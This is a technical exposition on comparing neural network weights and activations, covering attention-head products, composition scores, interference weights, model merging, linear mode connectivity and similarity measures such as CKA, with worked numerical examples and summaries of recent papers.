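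### The two products inside an attention head

A virtual weight between two MLPs describes an effect at one token position. Attention heads move information between positions. We can read a head's query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ and value-output product $W_O W_V$ because changes of coordinates inside the head cancel in both products.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) therefore uses the two products as the standard description of a head. In a model with RoPE, $W_Q^\top W_K$ alone describes only how a token attends to its own position, because RoPE puts a rotation between the two matrices at every other distance.

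Rotating the residual stream still changes the entries of both products. Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives numbers that don't depend on the rotation. For example, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ gives the direct effect that attending to each token has on the score of every next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries for a single head.

We can learn little from the query matrix alone, because we can multiply it by any nonzero number and divide the key matrix by the same number without changing the attention scores. Scaling the query matrix up increases its norm and shrinks its gradient by the same factor. For example, take a head whose attention score is $qk$, with $q = 2$ and $k = 3$, and suppose that the loss rises by 1 for each unit of $qk$. The gradient is then 3 for $q$ and 2 for $k$. If we change $q$ to 20 and $k$ to 0.3, the score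 is still 6, but the gradient is now 0.3 for $q$ and 20 for $k$.

Some methods use gradient size to decide which heads to remove from a model. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of heads by the combined gradient of their two matrices, as long as none of the gradients is zero. Under rescaling, each head's combined gradient has a minimum but no maximum, so we can start with the head that should rank last and rescale each of the others in turn until its gradient is larger than the previous head's.

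In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning. The gradient rankings selected 22 heads to remove from each version, and the selections differed in only four heads. After pruning, one version was 94.84 percent accurate and the other 50.92 percent, about as good as guessing.

These tests rescaled the models on purpose. The problem is probably milder in models that nobody has rescaled, since eight public models needed factors of only 0.84 to 1.08 to balance their paired matrices. But some compression methods routinely rescale weights, and a later pruning step then works from the rescaled weights. Multiplying each weight by its gradient avoids the problem in the example above, since $2 \times 3$ and $20 \times 0.3$ are both 6. Removing a head and measuring how much the output changes also avoids it.

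### Composition scores between heads

Two heads in different layers can work together if the later one reads what the earlier one writes. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues measures this with the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\mathrm{CS}(M', M) = \frac{\lVert M'M\rVert_F}{\lVert M'\rVert_F\,\lVert M\rVert_F}.$$

Here $M$ is the earlier head's value-output product. To measure how the earlier head affects the later head's keys, we take $M'$ to be the later head's query-key product. For queries we use the transpose of that product, and for values we use the later head's value-output product. The score lies between 0 and 1, and rotating the stream doesn't change it.

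Suppose the stream has four dimensions. The earlier head writes along the first axis with strength 10 and along the second with strength 1, so $M = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1, 0, 0)$. One later head has $M' = \mathrm{diag}(10, 0, 1, 0)$. The product has a single nonzero entry, 100, and $M$ and $M'$ each have norm $\sqrt{101}$, so the score is 100/101, or 0.99. Another later head has $M' = \mathrm{diag}(0, 10, 1, 0)$, and its score is 10/101, or 0.10. Both later heads read exactly one of the two directions that the earlier head writes, but the first reads the strong direction and the second reads the weak one.

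We also need to know what score unrelated heads would get. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and those the other reads. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, because its squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. Random matrices therefore score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.5 in the example and 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. A score of 0.1 would be well below chance in the example but almost three times chance in GPT-2 small.

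Elhage and colleagues used composition scores to study induction heads in a small two-layer model without MLPs. An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Its keys must therefore contain information about the preceding token, and the scores indicated that a first-layer head supplies this information by attending to the previous position.

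The researchers later corrected their diagram of the scores. Their software had reordered the factors of a matrix product, which is allowed when computing a trace but changes the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection, and it also shows a new one between two of the induction heads and a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate the score, as in the example with four dimensions. They also find that the score changes substantially in GPT-2 small when standard preprocessing simplifies the weights without changing the output. By the invariance argument, the raw score depends on more than the function the model computes.

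Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures only how much two subspaces overlap, regardless of strengths. It gives 1 for both later heads in the example. Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 percent of either measure, which researchers would look at first, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

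Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well the projection kernel and the composition score pick out 36 heads in a known circuit. The kernel averaged 0.40 and the composition score 0.27, where 1 is perfect. The kernel also did better in two other small models. However, connections outside the known circuit count as mistakes in this test even if they are real, and neither measure accounts for MLPs or normalization. The kernel also missed some connections that earlier experiments had established.

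A high score is best treated as a reason to run an experiment. *Talking Heads* (2024) recovered the same known circuit from GPT-2's weights using a version of the composition score that first splits each head's matrices into simpler parts. It then used the weights to find new connections to one of the heads, and interventions on the running model suggested that these connections help retrieve relevant information from the context. Whole heads may be the wrong unit to score, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that components of the value and output matrices with specialized roles extend over several heads.

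### Why unrelated features can have large virtual weights

Since many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers often compute virtual weights between features rather than neurons. They multiply the direction that an earlier feature writes by the direction that a later feature reads. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does this for vision models with cross-layer transcoders, sparse dictionaries that learn to imitate a model's MLPs. The weights between features stay the same no matter which features an image activates, so researchers hope to use them to find circuits that hold for all inputs.

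The difficulty is that a narrow stream forces unrelated features to interact. Suppose a model has three features but only two dimensions, and it writes and reads them along directions 120 degrees apart. The virtual weights are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model may need only the diagonal entries, but it can't set all the others to zero, because a product that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most 2. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such unwanted weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits for all inputs at once. They studied circuits one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these weights.

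### Interference weights in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, searched a trained transformer for interference weights, which they define as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, no normalization and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which produced about 331 million virtual weights. The query-key products alone account for 105 million, because each of the four heads has an entry for every pair of 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions). Together, the virtual weights reproduce the model exactly, except for the transcoder's error, which the researchers add back separately.

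They measured two things about a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, and $p$ contains the model's output probabilities, which also weight the variance. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a unit with activation $s$ to the score of a single token $j$, it simplifies to

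$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 toward a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 toward a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026, 130 times as much. Effectiveness also doesn't depend on the scale of the source, since doubling $s$ and halving $w$ cancel out.

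Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when we remove the weight. It is positive if the loss rises, which means the weight was improving the predictions, and negative if the weight was making them worse.

The clearest case of interference involves the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN," the model correctly predicts "E." But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favors "utions," which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. If $j$ is never the correct next token, removing a weight toward it changes the loss by the average of

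$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-w})\big),$$

which is negative for every positive $w$. This weight can therefore only do harm. It does very little, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN." When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and both are sensible continuations.

However, adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding leaves all probabilities unchanged but shifts all the direct weights from "IN" by the same amount. "Utions" would still have the highest weight, but the effect of removing that weight could change. So the harm from a single weight that feeds an output score depends partly on where we set zero.

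Large virtual weights can also be informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European." These large weights are quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. However, the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages promote Arabic script, and are ineffective or harmful.

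Looking at only one path can also be misleading. For example, one feature activates on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from token positions. Attention supplies almost exactly the opposite position signal, so the two nearly cancel. The direct path matters mainly because its negative weights stop the feature from activating on other whitespace.

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, and in each family of weights the most effective helpful one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Both kinds are common in the middle of the range, so effectiveness doesn't separate them there.

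Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

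So most virtual weights are dispensable, but the remaining 15 percent still amount to about 50 million, 17 times the original model's parameter count. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, though often only slightly. Better filtering is therefore unlikely to produce a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is a better set of features, in which fewer weights matter.

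We can't infer from a one-layer model how common interference is in large ones. It has no later layers that could cancel a harmful write or make use of it, and no normalization to change the strength of a connection from token to token. It is also an unusually clean test, because tokens and output scores don't have to be extracted by a dictionary. Between two middle layers, both ends of a virtual weight are features that some method had to find, so a strange connection could be an artifact of that method. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same research group had seen many virtual weights between features that were never active together over millions of tokens. Those weights look like interference, but the group had not measured their effect on the loss.

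For larger models, testing a few connections is more practical than scoring all of them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses weights to predict what features in Gemma and Llama models do, including which ones steer the attention of the next layer. It then checks the predictions by removing features.

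## Comparing weights between models

Unlike two layers of one model, which share a residual stream, two models share a coordinate system only if they have some training history in common. Models trained from the same checkpoint inherit its axes and neuron numbering, so we can subtract or average their weights directly. If the models were trained separately, we first have to match the neurons in one to those in the other, and a good match may not exist.

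### Models with a common ancestor

If $\theta_0$ is a base model and $\theta_A$ a fine-tuned version, researchers call the weight change $\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0$ a task vector. To combine two fine-tuned versions, they add both task vectors to the base:

$$\theta_0 + \lambda(\tau_A + \tau_B).$$

With $\lambda = 1/2$, this is the average of the two models. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) describes "model soups," which average several fine-tuned versions of one model to make it more accurate and robust.

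Comparing weights between models depends on how their neurons are numbered. Suppose two neurons of the base model have output weights (3, 1) and fine-tuning changes them to (3, 2). The task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, is then (0, 1). Swapping the two neurons in the fine-tuned model changes its weights to (2, 3) without affecting its behavior. But the task vector becomes (−1, 2), which is not the change that fine-tuning made.

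Fine-tuning could also change what neuron 300 does without moving it. Sweeney tested for this in the residual stream by running two models on the same text and finding the one-to-one pairing of coordinates with the highest total correlation. The search has to ignore the sign of each correlation, because RMSNorm models allow the signs of individual coordinates to be flipped. A flipped coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so a search for high positive correlations misses that match. Sweeney randomly reordered and flipped the coordinates of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that such a search recovered only about half of the partners, while ignoring the signs recovered all of them.

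Between models with the same base, 96.2 to 100 percent of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number in the other model. This is reliable enough to trace a model's ancestry. For example, every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the same-numbered coordinate in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The match was 91.5 percent with the parent's closest sibling and 0.2 percent with a model from the previous Qwen generation.

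Inherited numbering also lets people move adapters between models. A LoRA adapter is a small weight update, the product of two thin matrices, that people train instead of the full weights. Sweeney trained one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, then added it unchanged to the base version, whose accuracy rose from 54.9 to 84.4 percent. Realigning the coordinates first didn't help, giving 83.3 to 84.5 percent. An adapter moved from the base version to the Math version raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, so shared numbering doesn't guarantee a useful transfer. When Sweeney moved a sparse autoencoder, realignment raised its normalized error from 0.673 to between 0.817 and 1.115.

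Averaging also worked when both models kept the coordinates they inherited from their base model. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to sort news articles by topic and the other on Yelp reviews. A model with the average of their weights sorted 91.2 percent of the articles correctly. Sweeney then applied a random signed permutation to one copy, which doesn't change what that copy computes, and the averaged model's accuracy fell to 27.0 percent. Signed matching before averaging brought accuracy back to 91.3 percent, while matching without signs gave 24.9 percent.

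If someone relabels a model, keeping a record of the relabeling is safer than estimating it later. Sweeney relabeled copies of two base models, fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps and tried to recover the correspondence between runs. The recorded relabeling remained fully correct in every run. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, matching the final checkpoints recovered 60.3 percent of the coordinates, and chaining matches between successive checkpoints recovered 91.1 percent. For Llama 3.2 1B, chaining did slightly worse than direct matching. In its worst chain, two bad steps out of 750 scrambled nearly all the coordinates, and later steps couldn't undo this.

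Individual coordinates rarely match between models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney counted a coordinate as matched only if it had the same partner, with the same sign, on encyclopedia text, math problems and code. Only 0.5 to 3.1 percent passed, for example 28 of 896 between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For the 1.5-billion-parameter versions, no one-to-one map of all the coordinates predicted new activations better than guessing their average. A rotation explained 15 percent of the variance and an unrestricted linear map 47 percent, so the models share information, but not coordinate by coordinate.

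The few stable pairs seem to be real. Ten of the 28 had opposite signs. Sweeney pushed one coordinate of a stable pair hard in the first model and its partner hard in the second, then correlated the resulting changes in the output scores. The correlation averaged 0.185 with the fitted sign and −0.010 without it. The sign clearly matters, but a correlation of 0.185 is far too low to treat the paired coordinates as interchangeable.

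### Subliminal learning

A shared starting point can also affect what one model learns from another's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on these numbers also began to favor cats. They call this effect subliminal learning, and it didn't occur when the teacher and student had different base models.

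A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has the weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On some input, let $\phi$ be the gradient of the student's output with respect to its weights. The two outputs then differ by about $\delta\cdot\phi$, and a gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta(\delta\cdot\phi)\phi$. The dot product of this step with $\delta$ is

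$$\eta(\delta\cdot\phi)^2 \ge 0.$$

If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's weights to first order, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between their outputs mostly reflects the different starting points, and the argument no longer works.

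A common base isn't enough for subliminal learning, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions the update can use. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't see it in Llama 3.1. It also largely depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. At rank 32, removing the prompt reduced the rate from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

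These conditions weaken the evidence from failed transfers between different models, because transfer often fails between copies of the same model too. A successful transfer may also not be specific to one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that students recover similar traits together early in training, and that the effects become more distinct later.

### The loss barrier between independent runs

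Averaging two separately trained models usually ruins them, even if they compute the same function. Take the two networks from the earlier two-neuron example, which both compute $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Averaging their weights entry by entry gives

$$2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5x_1 + x_2).$$

On the input (1, −1), the original networks output 3 and their average outputs 0.5. If we swap the neurons of the second network before averaging, the average is $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which outputs 4. The average outputs 3 only if we also rescale the neurons.

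For real models, researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier. If $L$ is the loss, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \big((1-\lambda)L(\theta_A) + \lambda L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

The loss barrier between two models is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between their weights exceeds the linear interpolation of their losses. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) names two known ways to obtain such models. We can train two copies from a shared checkpoint, or train two models independently and then permute the neurons of one.

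### Matching neurons as an assignment problem

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained with SGD become linearly connected once their neurons are reordered correctly. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives practical methods for searching for the right order.

Activation matching starts by running both models on the same inputs. For each layer, it computes a table of scores $S_{ij}$ that measure how well the activations of neuron $i$ in model A agree with those of neuron $j$ in model B. It then looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This is a standard assignment problem, like giving each worker one job, and fast exact algorithms exist. Choosing the best partner for one neuron at a time can go wrong. Take the scores

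$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we first pair the neurons with the highest score, 0.9, the only remaining pair has a score of 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing totals 1.6.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of model B that minimizes the distance between the two weight vectors. The layers now depend on one another, because reordering the neurons of one layer also reorders the columns of the next layer's weight matrix. With more than two weight matrices, finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore approximate it:

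1. Start with the original order in every layer.
2. Pick a layer and keep the order of all the others fixed. Finding its best order is now an ordinary assignment problem, with scores based on the weights going into and out of each neuron.
3. Reorder the layer, and continue with the others until nothing changes.

This takes seconds to minutes. A third, much slower method adjusts the permutation to reduce the loss of the averaged model directly.

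All three methods eliminated or nearly eliminated the barrier between small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Ainsworth and colleagues also eliminated it between two ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. On the much harder ImageNet dataset, matching reduced the barrier by 67 percent.

The ResNets had to be 32 times as wide as usual to remove the barrier. Kiss and colleagues still report large barriers at one and two times the normal width. The search may have missed a good permutation, since even a three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about $10^{3498}$ possible neuron orders. But Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed networks, by means other than SGD, that no permutation can linearly connect, so linear connectivity depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

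Aligning language models that use RMSNorm requires sign flips as well as permutations. Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter models from different seeds and found a barrier of 1.68 between them. Permuting the residual coordinates of one model reduced the barrier to 0.66, and a signed permutation, which can also flip the sign of each coordinate, reduced it to 0.42.

### Aligning whole transformers

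Theus and colleagues use the larger symmetry group that becomes available after absorbing the normalization gains. To align model B with model A, they fit three things:

- **One rotation for the whole residual stream.** They collect the matrices that read from or write to the stream into $R_A$ and $R_B$ and find the orthogonal matrix $O$ that minimizes $\lVert R_A - R_B O\rVert_F$. This problem has an exact solution.
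- **A pairing of heads in each layer.** For every possible pair, they compare the query-key products and the value-output products in the rotated frame. The differences form the cost table of an assignment problem.
- **A permutation of the MLP neurons in each layer**, which they find by weight matching.

The result, called weight matching, is the starting point for "learned matching." Each training step averages the two models with a random weight between 0.4 and 0.6, measures the averaged model's loss on real data, and adjusts the alignment to reduce that loss. These adjustments never change the functions the original models compute.

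They tested this on Vision Transformers, which classify images, and on small GPT-2-style models trained on books. Both had 6 layers and 8 heads, with residual streams of 256 and 512 dimensions. For comparison, the smallest released GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The barriers were:

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
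| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The two GPT-2 models are closer than before but not fully connected, since a barrier of 0.41 still multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. Learning mainly refined the rotation and left the pairings of heads and neurons almost unchanged, so weight matching had already found most of the alignment.

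In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated this with GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters on five datasets. Barriers between models trained with the same optimizer ranged from 0.18 to 0.45. Replacing the straight line with two line segments that meet at a trainable midpoint reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, returned to straight lines and changed the coordinates of both models instead of fitting one to the other. They kept the permutations from weight matching and learned only the continuous changes, because learning permutations is inefficient in large models. Their results extend linear connectivity after alignment beyond toy models. The barrier between two language models with 160 million parameters was close to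 zero on Wikipedia text, and language models with billions of parameters had only small barriers. A large Vision Transformer kept more than 69 percent accuracy on ImageNet along the entire path.

### Does a low barrier mean the same mechanism?

A low barrier suggests, but may not prove, that two models work in the same way. If neuron 12 detected commas in one model and its partner detected French in the other, their average should detect neither well, and the loss should rise.

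Very wide networks are a counterexample to this reasoning. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged wide image classifiers without aligning them. At 32 times the normal width, the average of two ResNets lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without a permutation and 5.1 with the permutation found by weight matching, though both figures varied a lot between pairs. Even random permutations left the accuracy high. Rescaling the output scores, which doesn't change the predicted class, also nearly removed the loss barrier.

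A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose that network A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ with its first neuron and doesn't use its second, while B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with its second and doesn't use its first. Their average computes

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 x_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 x_2) = \tfrac14\big(A(x) + B(x)\big).$$

Neither neuron interferes with the other, so the average is a weakened version of both networks running side by side. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree in the data, rescaling the output removes the barrier, even though the networks use different inputs. Ito and colleagues found the same pattern in their wide networks, whose averages gave nearly the same outputs as an ensemble of the originals. This pattern depended on the weight matrices having low rank, which leaves much of the available space unused.

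When the alignment is learned, a low barrier is also partly a result of the fitting. Rotating a stream of 512 dimensions involves 130,816 free parameters, and learned matching chooses them to reduce the loss along the path between the models. The resulting path is real, because the alignment can't change what either model computes. But to interpret the low barrier, we need to know how low the same search could get it for models that work differently. A trainable midpoint adds even more freedom, since it is a whole model.

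In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) count two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. As a control, they trained one classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on the same images with a small added box whose position gave away the correct class. Moving the boxes at random hurt only the classifier trained with them, so the two relied on different information. No straight low-loss path connected the two models' weights, even after the researchers matched neurons by their activations, but curved low-loss paths were easy to find. A curved path is therefore poor evidence that two models share a mechanism. Testing for a straight path can reveal at least some differences in mechanism, but this control didn't include learned rotations or language models.

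Lubana and colleagues conclude that if a barrier remains between two models after accounting for symmetries, the models must use different mechanisms. This doesn't imply that models without a barrier use the same mechanisms. They also define "mechanism" more coarsely than interpretability researchers usually do. Two models could ignore the same changes to the input and still compute their answers with different circuits.

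A third model allows a stricter test of matching. If matched neurons have the same role, matching model A to B, B to C and C back to A should return every neuron to itself. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing evidence mostly supports the weaker claim that each pair of networks has its own permutation. It also found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, so a single consistent matching may be possible in some cases.

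There is some evidence that matching does more than find a low-loss path between two models. Kiss and colleagues moved the weights of wide ResNets a tenth of the way toward an aligned partner, and accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving toward an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that the aligned weights contain something useful to the first model.

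We can also avoid fitting an alignment by making neurons distinguishable before training. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) studies networks in which some weights have the same fixed random values in every run. Each neuron can then represent some features with smaller weights than others, which can lead training to assign the same feature to the same neuron each time. But this doesn't always work. For example, if a neuron gets no input from one pixel, it may recover the value from neighboring pixels, so neurons with different fixed weights can still take over each other's roles.

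### Similar behavior with a high barrier

A high barrier before alignment is very little evidence that two models behave differently. Sweeney compared TinyLlama with a copy that had only undergone a signed permutation and measured a barrier of 6.36, even though the two models compute the same function. Undoing the signed permutation reduced the barrier to zero, but undoing the permutation without correcting the signs gave a barrier of 6.47.

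A high barrier is more informative after alignment, but it can still mean that the search missed the right symmetry. Ordinary ResNets have similar performance and training curves from one run to the next, yet aligning them by permutation leaves a high barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that either their methods miss good permutations in narrow networks or some other kind of symmetry is involved.

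In some cases the barrier is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset and a network with two hidden neurons for which AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Muon favor separate sets of solutions. Both sets fit the training data perfectly but may differ on other inputs, and every continuous path between them reaches a loss of at least 0.5. In GPT-2-style models, by contrast, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along a bent path from a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The constructed network is very narrow, so we can't assume that its barrier is typical of large networks.

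Models can also have similar activations without any symmetry that relates their weights. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) therefore trained a separate network to predict the similarity of two models' activations from their weights. The network's design accounts for reordered neurons and the arbitrary coordinates inside attention heads, but it has to learn from examples which other weight differences affect the activations. Its predictions were good enough to help select corresponding layers in models it hadn't seen. Training it still requires measured similarity scores, so its predictions inherit any errors in those scores.

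## Similarity scores for activations: what CKA and its relatives measure

Measuring the similarity of activations requires only a set of $n$ inputs that both models can process, without any matching of weights. The activations form two tables, $X$ and $Y$, whose rows correspond to the same inputs. Their columns generally don't correspond, and one table may have more columns than the other. A similarity score reduces the two tables to one number without requiring the columns to be matched. Most scores first subtract each column's mean, so $X$ and $Y$ denote the centered tables from here on.

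### Five scores and one small example

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of $X$'s columns and the weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations.

Procrustes distance allows only a rotation or reflection $Q$ between the tables and measures what is left over:

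$$\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the tables differ in width, we can add columns of zeros to the narrower one, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) explain in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out that this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations. An angular version removes this dependence by using the cosine $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* / (\lVert X\rVert_F \lVert Y\rVert_F)$.

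The remaining scores never fit a map between the models. They compare the inputs with one another inside each model, then ask whether the two models agree. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists of distances. Linear CKA uses dot products:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

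The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every input's activations with every other's, and CKA is the cosine between two such matrices flattened into vectors. Mutual nearest neighbors, a cruder measure, lists the $k$ other inputs closest to each input in each model and reports the average fraction that the two lists share.

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose that four inputs have these activations in two models:

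$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Halving the first column of $X$ and doubling the second gives $Y$, so the CCA score is 1, the maximum. The Procrustes cosine is 0.80 and CKA is 0.47. RSA with ordinary distances gives −0.44, because the two inputs furthest apart in one model are the closest together in the other.

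### Choosing what to ignore

Similarity scores can give different answers without any of them being wrong. Each score treats certain differences between two models as irrelevant, so choosing a score means choosing what counts as "the same." Saha, He and Khosla (2026) formalize this in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*. They pick a group of transformations and treat two representations as equivalent if a transformation in the group turns one into the other, at least approximately.

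| Score | Ignores invertible maps? | Ignores rotations? | Ignores overall scale? | Ignores reordering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | Only in the angular version | Yes |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-to-one matching by correlation | No | No | Yes | Yes |

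The last row is the axis-by-axis matching that researchers use to test for privileged bases. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes another score that is sensitive to what individual neurons respond to. Implementation details can also change a row. For example, if RSA correlates two activations instead of measuring the distance between them, it subtracts each activation's mean over its coordinates, as LayerNorm does, so a rotation can change the result.

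The invariances of CKA in the table only partly match the symmetries of a transformer. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, a rotation doesn't change the function, and CKA is correctly unaffected by it. Attention keys allow any invertible map if the model doesn't use RoPE, so two models with identical outputs can have keys with a CKA below 1. For MLP neurons, CKA can instead overstate similarity. It is 1 for two layers that differ by a rotation, although the nonlinear function acts differently on them.

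### Why CKA ignores rotations and not all invertible maps

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They accept the argument that a similarity score could ignore every invertible map because the next layer's weights can undo it, but they give three reasons why it should not.

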